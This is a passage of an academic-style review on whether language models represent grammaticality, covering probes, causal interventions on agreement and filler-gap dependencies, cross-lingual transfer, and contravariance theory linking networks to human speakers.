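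We can study a model's mechanisms without treating it as a theory, so this dispute matters less here than the claim about what models contain. That claim doesn't follow from the fact that models only output probabilities. A model computes its probabilities from many internal states, and one of them could track whether a sentence is grammatical.

### Competence as an inference

Futrell and Mahowald answer Fox and Katzir in a note to their target article. They first point out that we can distinguish competence from performance in a network, for example by treating the information in its vectors as competence and a simple decoder's success in extracting it as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, by He, Nie and colleagues, similarly uses activation patterns to study competence and output measures to study performance.

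This makes the standard for competence too low. If the decoder is a researcher's probe, the proposal counts information as competence even if the network's later layers never use it, but a speaker's knowledge of grammar is supposed to help produce their sentences. The proposal works better if the decoder is the rest of the network, but then only an intervention can show what information the network extracts.

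They also argue that we never observe competence directly in people either. We infer it because it helps explain what people say and how they judge sentences, and we could do the same for networks. This seems right, but the inference still needs evidence. Bock and Miller's students made far more errors after singular subjects than after plural ones, which would be hard to explain if they were following a different rule. For a network, we would need similar evidence that its errors come from something other than its knowledge.

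### Ways to fail despite competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe several ways this could happen. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions, which avoids the question of whether machines know anything. On this definition, a system can perform well without competence, like a student who cheats, or perform badly despite having it, as a nervous student may. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are careful not to infer competence from a model's successes but readily infer incompetence from its failures.

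A model may fail a grammar test because the test also demands an ability other than grammatical knowledge. Katzir's question about the duck required GPT-4 to compare two words and explain the choice. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) compared such questioning with checking whether a model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The models often did better on the direct check. People had also outperformed models on agreement in nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen (2024) put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

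A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) found that models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families, answering without first writing out their reasoning, got steadily worse at nested clauses as the nesting deepened. From the third level on, they did better on sentences that described plausible events, which suggests that they were guessing from meaning. These results contradict the claim in the slides of Katzir's 2026 lecture that there is "no evidence for difficulty" with nested clauses in language models.

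Letting a model think before it answers also sometimes helps. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models on sentences so hard that people averaged only 28.3%. Thinking first helped only models above a certain size, and it often made no difference on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to expect the wrong structure.

Neither result shows that the models already had the relevant knowledge. A steady decline could mean that a limited memory is filling up, or that the models have learned shallow nesting better than deep nesting. A model that reasons in writing may solve the problem in a new way, perhaps by rewriting the sentence as several short ones.

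Millière and Rathkopf give a cleaner example, from a model built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) that can refine its internal state many times without producing any text. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something is too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model's answer was the jars, but after more rounds it changed to the glow sticks, which is correct. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. The test concerns common sense rather than grammar, but it shows that extra time can help a network even when the network has learned nothing new.

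Finally, one mechanism may interfere with another. In the network that learned clock arithmetic, memorised answers kept obstructing the general method for a while after it formed. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied may show such interference in grammar, because its long-range units almost always still held the subject's number when it chose the wrong verb. Millière and Rathkopf argue that interference does not merely show the competence to be fragile, because the competent mechanism is separate from the interfering one and researchers can isolate what it does.

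This answers the objection, but it doesn't tell us which mechanism is the competence. With its short-range units silenced, the LSTM might always make the verb agree with the subject. With its long-range units silenced, it might always make the verb agree with the last noun. We call the first result competence because it matches the linguist's rule. Millière and Rathkopf can accept this, since they define competence relative to a standard. Katzir could still object that the standard is ours, not the network's. People who say "The key to the cabinets are" can recognise the mistake afterwards, so the standard is their own. For a network to have its own standard, something inside it would have to mark that string as wrong, however high a probability the network gives it.

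### Why likelihood is not enough

A string's probability is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical, even for a model that has learned the grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this by treating each string as the product of a message and an attempt to express it, which either follows the grammar or contains errors. The probability of a string *s* is then a sum over possible messages *m*:

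P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*)

where *g* is 1 if the attempt follows the grammar and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an error happens with a small probability *ε*, and *K* different errors are possible. If we ignore the chance of producing the same string by a slip from some other message, the correct string has probability P(*m*)(1 − *ε*), and a version with one particular error has probability P(*m*)*ε*(1 − *ε*)/*K*. The first is *K*/*ε* times the second, whatever the message. Here are invented numbers with *ε* = 0.01 and *K* = 10.

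| String | Probability of the message | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets is missing | 10<sup>−8</sup> | about 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| The key to the cabinets are missing | 10<sup>−8</sup> | about 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| The key to the cabinets is yodelling | 10<sup>−13</sup> | about 10<sup>−13</sup> |
| The key to the cabinets are yodelling | 10<sup>−13</sup> | about 10<sup>−16</sup> |

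Within each pair, the correct string is 1,000 times as likely as the incorrect one. But no cut-off separates correct strings from incorrect ones, because the incorrect "are missing" is 100 times as likely as the correct "is yodelling". GPT-2 likewise gives the incorrect "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu and colleagues confirmed the predictions of their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese.

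On this account, even a model that grasped grammaticality perfectly would have no cut-off, although some critics have taken the lack of one as evidence that models don't grasp it. But the account doesn't show that any model grasps grammaticality. The variable *g* belongs to a theory of how people produce text, and a network could learn roughly the right probabilities without having a state that corresponds to *g*. To find out whether a network has such a state, we have to examine its internal activity.

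### A probe for grammaticality

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a network's internal values. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg's collection of books, and corrupted them by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. One shuffled sentence read "you reading Spencer Have been?" The probe learned to tell the originals from the corrupted versions using the network's state at the end of each sentence.

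They did this for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had written or collected, and compared the results with those from using the average log probability that the model gave to the words of each sentence. The table shows the approximate range across the six models. For single sentences, the score is the chance that a random grammatical sentence ranks above a random ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 0.5.

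| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, matched pairs | 75–79% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, single sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, single sentences | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences | 0.51–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

On matched pairs testing subject-verb agreement, the probes scored from 88% to 97%, beating string probability in five of the six models and tying with it in the other. This is impressive because few of the random corruptions would have resembled an agreement error. String probability did better on pairs that tested ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply.

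Wang and colleagues also compared plausible sentences such as "The actor won the award" with less plausible ones such as "The actor won the battle". Both kinds are grammatical, so a probe for grammaticality should distinguish them poorly. The probes distinguished them much less well than string probability did, which suggests that the probes weren't just measuring how likely a sentence was. Their scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47).

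The probes also worked to some extent in other languages. The researchers tested the English-trained probes for the four Llama and Gemma models on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. On single sentences, the probes almost always did better than string probability. In Swedish, for example, the largest model's probe scored 0.83, against 0.66 for string probability. On matched pairs in Dutch, however, string probability did better in all four models. Probes trained on languages other than English transferred less well.

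A probe still worked well with only a selected 0.01% of the network's values, or about ten. Probes that used randomly chosen values also did much better than guessing, but they fell further behind probes that used selected values as the number of values shrank. The information therefore seems to be spread through most of the network, with some values carrying much more of it than others.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested more directly whether such probes rely on likelihood. They used an even simpler probe, the difference between a network's average states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one experiment they trained it only on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on likelihood would have learned to give the wrong answers, but accuracy on new sentences fell by at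 most 3.19 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

The probes also detected errors from the word where the sentence went wrong, but not at the word before it. They generalised from one kind of error to others. A probe trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded on other grammatical contrasts 55.9% of the time, and on contrasts such as plausibility or truth 11.2% of the time. Li and Kim concluded that the probes pick up a mixture of grammaticality and other properties, with grammaticality the stronger part.

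### What the probes leave open

If Katzir means that models contain no information that separates correctness from likelihood, these results count heavily against the claim. But Wang and colleagues never changed the states that their probes read, so they didn't show that the models use this information. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) found information that the model used and information that it didn't use in the same vectors. The vectors encoded how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing this information changed which structures the model preferred. They also encoded an error signal that could have helped the model adapt to recent sentences, but the model didn't use it when producing text.

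A state could also differ after an ungrammatical sentence merely because the network gave the last few words a low probability. The results on plausibility make this less likely if the difference depends on the probability of particular words, since "battle" is also unlikely after "The actor won the". They don't rule out an effect of an unlikely kind of word, such as a noun where only a verb would fit. Such an effect would reflect some knowledge of grammar, but it might occur without the network ever treating the sentence as ungrammatical.

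The missing intervention matters more because random values succeeded. If a probe can detect grammaticality almost anywhere in the network, its success at one place doesn't show that the network uses the information there. Wang and colleagues could also predict 51% to 73% of the variation in string probability from the network's internal states. Changing a state to make a sentence "more grammatical" might therefore also make it more probable, and researchers would have to measure both effects.

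### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would look for a state that tracks grammaticality, show that the model uses it, and separate it from both likelihood and limits on computation. Researchers could begin with Li and Kim's direction, trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes the interventions they would need, which it applies to the direction that marks what language a model is using. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the state. Erasing removes the state's component along the direction:

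new state = *h* − ((*h* − *μ*)·*d*) *d*

Here *h* is the state, *μ* is the average state, and *d* is a vector of length 1 along the direction. As a control, the researchers would add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If these had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to that direction.

Researchers would also need to measure whether the model treats a sentence as correct, for example by asking it for a rating. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) does this for general statements such as "Tigers have stripes", steering the model's states and recording the change in the probability-weighted average of its possible ratings. The study also notes that, just before the model answers, a direction may partly encode the number it is about to give, so steering there can change the rating without changing how the model judges the sentence. Steering while the model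 is still reading the sentence would be safer.

Ratings would show only that the model uses the state to answer questions about grammar. Speakers also use their knowledge when they talk, so the researchers should check whether steering changes what the model writes next. For instance, the model might become more or less likely to correct the verb after "The key to the cabinets are".

To separate grammaticality from likelihood, they could use the following tests.

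| Test | If the state tracks grammaticality | If the state tracks likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Steer toward "grammatical" | The model accepts "The key to the cabinets were missing" more readily but still finds "won the battle" less plausible than "won the award" | The model finds both the error and the implausible sentence more acceptable |
| Put a story about runaway vegetables before "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" | The sentence becomes more probable, but the state hardly changes | The state changes along with the probability |
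| Erase the direction | The model gets worse at rejecting errors but can still tell plausible events from implausible ones | The model gets worse at both |

To separate grammaticality from limits on computation, the researchers would need sentences on which the model fails. They could take openings like "The key to the cabinets" after which the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", add "are", and run the model on the result. If the model's errors are errors of competence, as Katzir says, the state should mark "are" as correct. If the state marks "are" as wrong, the model has detected an error in the word it predicted, much as people notice mistakes when they reread what they have written. The researchers could then silence units that track the last noun, or give a model like Geiping's more rounds of refinement. If the model then gave "is" the higher probability, and the state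 had marked "are" as wrong even before the change, the earlier failure would look like one of performance.

A negative result would be less informative, because the model might represent grammaticality in a way that a single direction doesn't capture. Katzir would find it hard to dismiss a positive result just because the model learned only from likelihoods. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Katzir distinguishes the role of probability in learning from its role in the resulting knowledge, and argues that a probabilistic learner can acquire a grammar that contains no probabilities.

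## From one construction to a grammar

Nearly all the causal experiments so far concern subject-verb agreement, and most use sentences built from a few templates. But linguists value principles that explain many constructions, including questions and relative clauses, in sentences of any length. Experiments on one construction leave most of what such a principle covers untested. The obvious next step is to find a mechanism using one kind of sentence and test whether it also works in others that the grammar treats alike.

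### Fillers and gaps

The standard example of such a unifying principle is the filler-gap dependency. In "I know who the man liked", nothing follows "liked", but we understand "who" as its object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Each requires the other, so "I know that the man liked" is incomplete because it has no filler for the gap, and "I know who the man liked him" is wrong because "him" occupies the place where the gap should be. The filler and the gap can be far apart, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", with no grammatical limit on the distance.

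In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven constructions of this kind and counted how often each occurs in 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Construction | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked | 308, with the next row |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | |
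| Direct question | Who did the man like? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was... | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was... | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | 6 |

In 1977 Chomsky argued that a single operation produces questions, relative clauses, clefts and several other constructions. In most current theories, these constructions have a lot in common, though each has its peculiarities. For example, a direct question puts "did" before the subject, and a cleft needs no question word. A network might predict the right words whether it used one mechanism for all seven constructions or a separate one for each. Earlier evidence pointed toward separate mechanisms. Katherine Howitt and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on some filler-gap constructions, tested them on others, and found little generalisation.

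### Moving a gap between constructions

Boguraev and colleagues tested Transformers from the Pythia family on pairs of sentence openings that differed only in the filler, such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The model should predict a full stop after the first and an object such as "him" after the second. At each layer and word position, they used distributed alignment search to find the direction in the model's activations along which swapping values between the two openings best reverses this prediction.

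The researchers then tested the direction on clefts, which they had left out of the search. "It was clear that the man liked" resembles a cleft but has no filler. If a direction found without clefts makes the model expect a full stop after these words, the model must mark gaps in clefts at least partly as it marks them in other constructions.

The score is the change in the log ratio of the two continuations' probabilities, so patching the attention head in the earlier invented example would score 3.69. The table gives the average scores implied by the researchers' statistical analysis of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In each search they left out one construction and used the other six. They also varied whether the filler was a person or a thing, which usually means changing "who" to "what".

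| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Constructions used in the search, same type of filler | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Left-out construction, same type of filler | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Constructions used in the search, other type of filler | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Left-out construction, other type of filler | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, a direction worked almost as well on a construction left out of the search for it as on those included. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results, and this is good evidence of shared machinery. But changing the type of filler weakened the effect more than changing the construction did, even though English grammar forms the gap in the same way for people and things. At the filler's position, the direction kept half its effect on a left-out construction, but less than a third on a familiar construction with the other type of filler.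 Boguraev and colleagues compare this sensitivity to filler type to human speech, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if some of its words recur.

Two control tasks make the transfer more convincing. One tested agreement in sentences like "The boys that the man liked are". The other used sentences in which the verb alone determines whether an object follows, such as "liked", which takes one, and "ran", which doesn't. The second control matters because a direction that meant only "no object comes next" would work in all seven constructions even if it had nothing to do with fillers. In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly less effect on both controls than on the filler-gap sentences at every position.

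A construction's frequency also seems to affect transfer. Directions found in common constructions tended to work in others, though this trend was weak, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions found in others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that questions are common enough for models to develop a solid mechanism for them, which the models then use for constructions such as pseudo-clefts. Relative clauses and topicalization don't fit these trends. Relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions, but directions found in them didn't transfer widely. Topicalization is as rare as the pseudo-cleft, but it responded little to directions from other constructions. The researchers explain both exceptions by how much these constructions differ from the rest, since transfer was stronger between constructions that shared features, such as the type of filler phrase. This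 is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the exceptions, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

Sentences with two clauses gave weaker results. The researchers took directions found in one-clause sentences and tested them on sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked as far as "the nurse", where nothing yet indicates a second clause. The effect fell sharply at "said" and recovered gradually, until it was clearly above the controls at "liked". Linguists consider the dependency the same with or without the extra clause, but the clause evidently changes how these models process it, at least in the middle of the sentence.

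### The components that do the work

A direction found by search can also fit its training sentences too closely. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested this on the same seven constructions in Pythia-1B. When they changed both the vocabulary and the template, the directions found by search no longer worked well. Patching whole components gave consistent results on familiar and new sentences, probably because it requires no training and so cannot overfit. But patching a whole component also swaps whatever else that component carries.

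In all seven constructions, the same few attention heads in the middle layers brought information about the filler to the verb. Kumon and Yanaka also examined words like "any", which need a suitable context. "No student liked any" can begin a normal sentence, but "The student liked any" usually can't. But the researchers found no common mechanism across eight such contexts, including conditionals and questions, and the components that mattered varied. Linguists too have struggled to state one condition that covers all these contexts.

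The researchers then amplified the three most important heads by up to 50% and tested the model on BLiMP, the matched pairs described earlier. Results for filler-gap sentences improved or stayed as high as before. The researchers had found the heads using only sentences with gaps in object position, but this was also true of sentences with gaps in subject position and after prepositions, which is the kind of generalisation a grammar predicts.

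But the model also got better at agreement when a phrase or clause came between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads help with hierarchical structure in general. Their suggestion is compatible with the poor transfer to agreement in Boguraev and colleagues' controls, because one head can carry different kinds of information along different directions. Finding the same heads in two constructions is therefore weaker evidence for a shared category than finding the same direction, since agreement and questions might both use a head that simply moves information forward.

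### Where a gap is not allowed

A grammar also has to specify where gaps can't occur. Linguists call a phrase that can't contain a gap an island. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong because the gap is in only one of two phrases joined by "and". Yet most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which seems to have the same structure.

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) used sentences of this kind and another team's ratings of them from 442 people. In 25 language models, how strongly the model predicted a gap correlated with the ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80. The researchers then used plain questions without "and", such as "I saw what she got", to find directions in three small models. These directions also worked in phrases joined by "and", and worked best where the model itself predicted a gap. They conclude that the models use their ordinary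 filler-gap mechanism in these phrases but block it to varying degrees.

They also looked for what causes the blocking, and found a direction in GPT-2, at the word "and", that separated the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones. When they ran 100,000 short passages from books through the model, phrases like "crept up and stolen" fell toward the acceptable end and phrases like "meat and bread" fell toward the unacceptable end. This suggests that "and" has two uses, one linking the stages of an event and the other listing things. Linguists have made similar proposals, usually with a sharper boundary between the two.

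The hypothesis is worth testing on people, but the direction may track something simpler. A basic classifier given only averaged word vectors for the first verb phrase, such as "looked down", correctly sorted all 16 phrases that the researchers had used to find the direction. The model could therefore have distinguished these cases by their words alone, without representing two kinds of "and". Boguraev and Mahowald say they can't rule out surface properties such as whether the first verb takes an object.

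### From English to other languages

If a direction found in English works in Spanish, it can't depend only on particular English words. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) was an early test of such transfer. In Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, the same attention head supplied the subject's number in both languages. Adding the English plural direction to this head's output made the model prefer plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Some late neurons mattered more in Spanish, so the circuits weren't identical. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* later extended the comparison to 29 languages, four of which show no agreement in the sentences tested.

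Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features in 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders on two eight-billion-parameter models: Llama 3, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23, a multilingual model. For each grammatical concept and language, they trained a probe and picked the 32 features that most influenced it. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the top 32 in all 15 languages that mark gender.

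In Llama 3, removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. However, both figures measure only the probes' accuracy, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model generated.

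They therefore also intervened while Llama 3 was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and seldom altered the other two. But for some concepts, one feature often wasn't enough. The researchers also had to push features beyond their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. The experiment shows that one feature can control a grammatical property in several languages, but it is less clear how much the models rely on that feature when no one intervenes.

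A broader test appeared in August 2026. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* covers fifteen languages and four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. It examines three phenomena:

- Number agreement, as in "The men near the cabinet are"
- Gender agreement in pronouns, as in "Mary lied because she"
- Filler-gap dependencies, as in "I know what she saw"

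The researchers couldn't run every test in every language, because Chinese verbs, for instance, don't agree in number. They ran all three tests in seven European languages. For each phenomenon, they found a direction in one language and swapped values along it in the others.

The directions had significantly larger effects when transferred between languages than they had on either of two controls. One control tested a different phenomenon. The other kept the opening of the sentence but measured unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are". A direction for number should not change the relative probability of those words, and it largely did not.

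These controls don't rule out a direction that only promotes the word "are" and its translations, so the researchers replaced "is" and "are" with "has" and "have" and made similar changes in the other languages. The directions for number still transferred. The evidence for filler-gap dependencies was weaker. With new continuations, transfer was significantly better than transfer to a different phenomenon, but at most positions it was not significantly better than transfer to the unrelated words. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of languages and the very high scores within each language, which make transfer look small.

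Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. An increase of one standard deviation in the syntactic distance between two languages lowered the score by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the phenomenon and position. The researchers take this as evidence that the directions do more than match words with their translations, since word matching should work equally well for every pair. But languages with similar syntax also tend to share more related words and word pieces, and the study found that these measures are correlated. Transfer based partly on vocabulary could therefore show the same pattern. Stronger evidence against a vocabulary explanation is that transfer exceeded the controls even between languages with different scripts, which have hardly any word pieces in common.

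The amount of training text in each language explained little of the pattern. In the one model with public training data, languages whose mechanisms transferred readily to others also tended to receive transfer readily, and these were usually the languages most similar to the rest. Among the English constructions, by contrast, transfer seemed to run from common constructions to rare ones. Each comparison covered only 7 to 13 languages, so the correlations are at most suggestive.

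### Sharing that cuts across the grammar

In all these studies, shared machinery is evidence for a grammatical category, but in German it can be evidence against one. German has six singular forms of "the", and the right one depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence.

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | *der* | *das* | *die* |
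| Accusative | *den* | *das* | *die* |
| Dative | *dem* | *dem* | *der* |
| Genitive | *des* | *des* | *der* |

The German article *der* is used with both masculine nominative and feminine dative nouns, which share neither gender nor case. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, used this overlap to test whether models choose articles by rule or from memorised associations between articles and contexts. They calculated how a model's weights would have to change for it to prefer *die* to *der* with masculine nominative nouns, then made a small change of that kind. If the model tracks gender and case, the change should affect article choice for masculine nominative nouns and perhaps for others related to them by gender or case. It should not make *die* more likely with feminine dative nouns just because they also take *der*.

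In GermanBERT, it did. The effect was largest for the masculine nouns (0.30 standard deviations), but it was also significant for feminine dative nouns (0.16) and feminine genitive nouns (0.12). It was close to zero in text with no articles to predict. Changes aimed at the same pair of articles also involved many of the same weights, whatever the gender and case. Among the 1,000 most affected weights, the largest overlap between two such changes averaged between 75% and 90% across the six models, compared with 39% for changes involving different articles. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that a rule can't fully explain the models' behaviour and that they rely at least partly on memorised associations.

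The results are more compatible with a rule than this suggests. Even a speaker who correctly works out gender and case must then produce a word, and both combinations lead to *der*. A change to the weights that produce *der* would affect every noun that takes it, even if an earlier part of the network had applied the rule correctly. The researchers trained their method to propose no change when given nouns of other genders and cases. But they didn't train the change itself to leave those nouns unaffected, so some effect on them is unsurprising.

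The shifts were also tiny. In GermanBERT, the probability of *die* with masculine nominative nouns rose by an average of 0.04 percentage points. The largest model, a Llama with about three billion parameters, did not show the clearest sign of spillover, though the researchers had to add a special component to it for predicting articles. Locating the problem would require intervening before the model selects a word. If changing a noun's gender there produced the right article in all four cases, the later overlap would be weak evidence about whether the model knows the rule.

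The study does identify a requirement for the other experiments. Shared machinery supports a grammatical principle only if the sharing follows grammatical structure rather than wording. The best test cases are sentences that contain the same words but differ in structure, or have the same structure but few words in common. The pair "It was clear that" and "It was the boy that" provides a partial test for gaps, because both contain "that" but only the second has a filler.

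### Distance and depth

Probes give further reason to doubt that a representation found in simple sentences covers the whole grammar. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues studied probes that recover a sentence's structure from the distances between its words' hidden states. In a linguist's tree, a subject is one step from its verb however many words come between them. The probe learns to transform the hidden states so that the distances between them match the number of steps in the tree.

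The researchers trained such probes on BERT and two models with seven billion parameters, then tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 constructed sentences. The probes often failed when related words were far apart. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell as structures became more deeply nested. At a depth of ten in ordinary text, the trained probes did about as badly as the untransformed states.

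They also confused subjects with other nouns. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", they often linked the verb to the nearer noun, and did worse when both nouns had the same number. This suggests that they used matching number as a clue to which noun was the subject, whereas in the linguist's rule the subject determines the verb's number.

More encouragingly, how predictable a word was had little effect on the probes, so they were not simply picking out familiar combinations of words. The model may also encode distant relations in a form that this kind of probe can't detect, or only at the word where it uses them. Still, the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b also worked less well with adverbs, and directions found in short questions worked less well with extra clauses. Three different methods have found representations that work best when the relevant words are close together or the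 structure is simple.

### New words, deeper clauses and untried constructions

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested two probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which keeps English grammar but replaces many of the words with nonsense. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that the probes' success did not carry over to these sentences. A similar test would make the intervention studies more convincing, because most of their test sentences use ordinary words that appear often in the models' training data.

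Researchers could extend the invented-noun test suggested earlier to German articles. A prompt could introduce *der Blaff* and then require the noun as an object. A model that follows the rule should produce *den Blaff*, even though it can't have memorised the noun's articles. Researchers could then use a direction found with familiar nouns to change the gender of *Blaff*, and check whether the article changes correctly in every grammatical case. Drechsel and colleagues cite earlier studies with invented words in which even strong models generalised unevenly, but those studies tested only behaviour. For filler-gap dependencies, researchers could introduce an invented verb that takes an object and see whether the direction found with familiar verbs controls the gap after it.

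*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of different frequencies. Circuits found with common and rare nouns differed in their connections, but no more than circuits found with different samples of equally common nouns. This suggests that word frequency had little effect on the circuits. Circuits found in different constructions may also differ by chance, so researchers need to repeat the search within each construction before comparing them.

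Sentences with more embedded clauses would test whether a mechanism applies at any depth, as the grammar does. A researcher could take a direction found in one-clause questions and intervene on it in questions with two, three and four clauses, while also measuring how well the model handles the same questions without intervention. If the intervention's effect and the model's accuracy decline together, the model may be running short of the computation it needs, as people do in sentences with many nested clauses. If the model keeps predicting the gap correctly but the intervention stops having an effect, the model must be using another mechanism in longer sentences, and the direction covers only part of what the linguist's principle covers.

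The hardest test would use constructions that have not yet been tried. Chomsky's 1977 proposal also covered sentences like "The boy is easy to like", where "the boy" is understood as the object of "like". In "The boy is eager to like him", "the boy" is understood as the subject of "like", and "him" is the object. Up to "like", the two sentences differ only in the adjective, and neither contains a question word. If a direction found in questions and relative clauses made a model treat "eager to like" as it treats "easy to like", shared wording could hardly explain the transfer. If the direction had no such effect, and the model handled both sentences correctly without the intervention, that would suggest that the model's category of gap is narrower than the linguist's.

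The rule a network will learn is hard to predict from its training data alone. Futrell and Mahowald describe two studies in which networks learned to turn statements into questions. Recurrent networks in the first study learned a rule based on word order, while networks in the second, trained on the same data with a different objective, learned the rule based on structure. Futrell and Mahowald also acknowledge that models' representations "do not always generalize as we think humans do".

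In some theories, the filler moves from the gap to the front of the clause. In others, nothing moves, and each phrase between the filler and the gap carries a mark that something is missing. Both kinds of theory treat questions, relative clauses and clefts alike, so even complete transfer among these constructions would support the category of gap that the theories share but wouldn't show which kind of theory is right.

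## From networks to human speakers

Suppose researchers had shown beyond doubt that some language model makes verbs agree by storing the subject's number until it reaches the verb. English speakers may do the same, or they may look up the number only when they reach the verb. Both procedures produce the same verb form, so we can't infer from the model's success which one people use.

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) use a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-possibly explanations, which show one way something could come about, and how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism responsible. Once we know the model's algorithm, we have a how-possibly explanation of human agreement. Researchers disagree about what would make it more than that.

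### Do hard tasks have few solutions?

The best-known reason to expect more is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well, so the more alike any two systems that do it well should be. Networks of almost any design can tell a circle from a square, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs, and evolution may have had to produce something similar to what those networks do.

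The best support for the principle comes from vision. Networks trained to label photographs predict the activity of cells in the primate visual system through a fitted linear map. The order of processing also matches. Early layers best predict V1, an early visual area of the cortex, and late layers best predict the inferotemporal cortex, where the pathway for recognising objects ends. Futrell and Mahowald cite this evidence when they treat mechanisms in language models as hypotheses about the brain.

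Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map converts one network's states into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match one to one, apart from scale. Suppose that two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Then, under some further conditions,

share of units that match ≥ *m* / *d*

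where *d* is the number of units in the earlier layer and *m* is the smallest number that any network of that design must use there to do the task as well. If the layer has 1,000 units and nobody could do the task with fewer than 700, at least 70% of the units have a counterpart in the other network. A hard task, in this sense, is one that needs nearly all the units.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks match at their last layer and neither has redundant units, they almost always match at earlier layers too. In practice the last layers match only roughly, and the guarantee weakens with each step back. If the mismatch can double at each step, after ten layers it can be about a thousand times as large. They leave open whether brains and trained networks are free of redundancy, and whether learning tends to produce the rare cases where earlier layers don't match.

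Language models give some reason to doubt the assumption about redundancy. In BERT, for example, information about number seems to reach the verb by several routes. The theorems also apply to the units inside a Transformer's attention and neuron layers, but not to the running total between layers, which is where Hao and Linzen found the direction for number. We therefore shouldn't expect that direction to have a matching cell in the brain.

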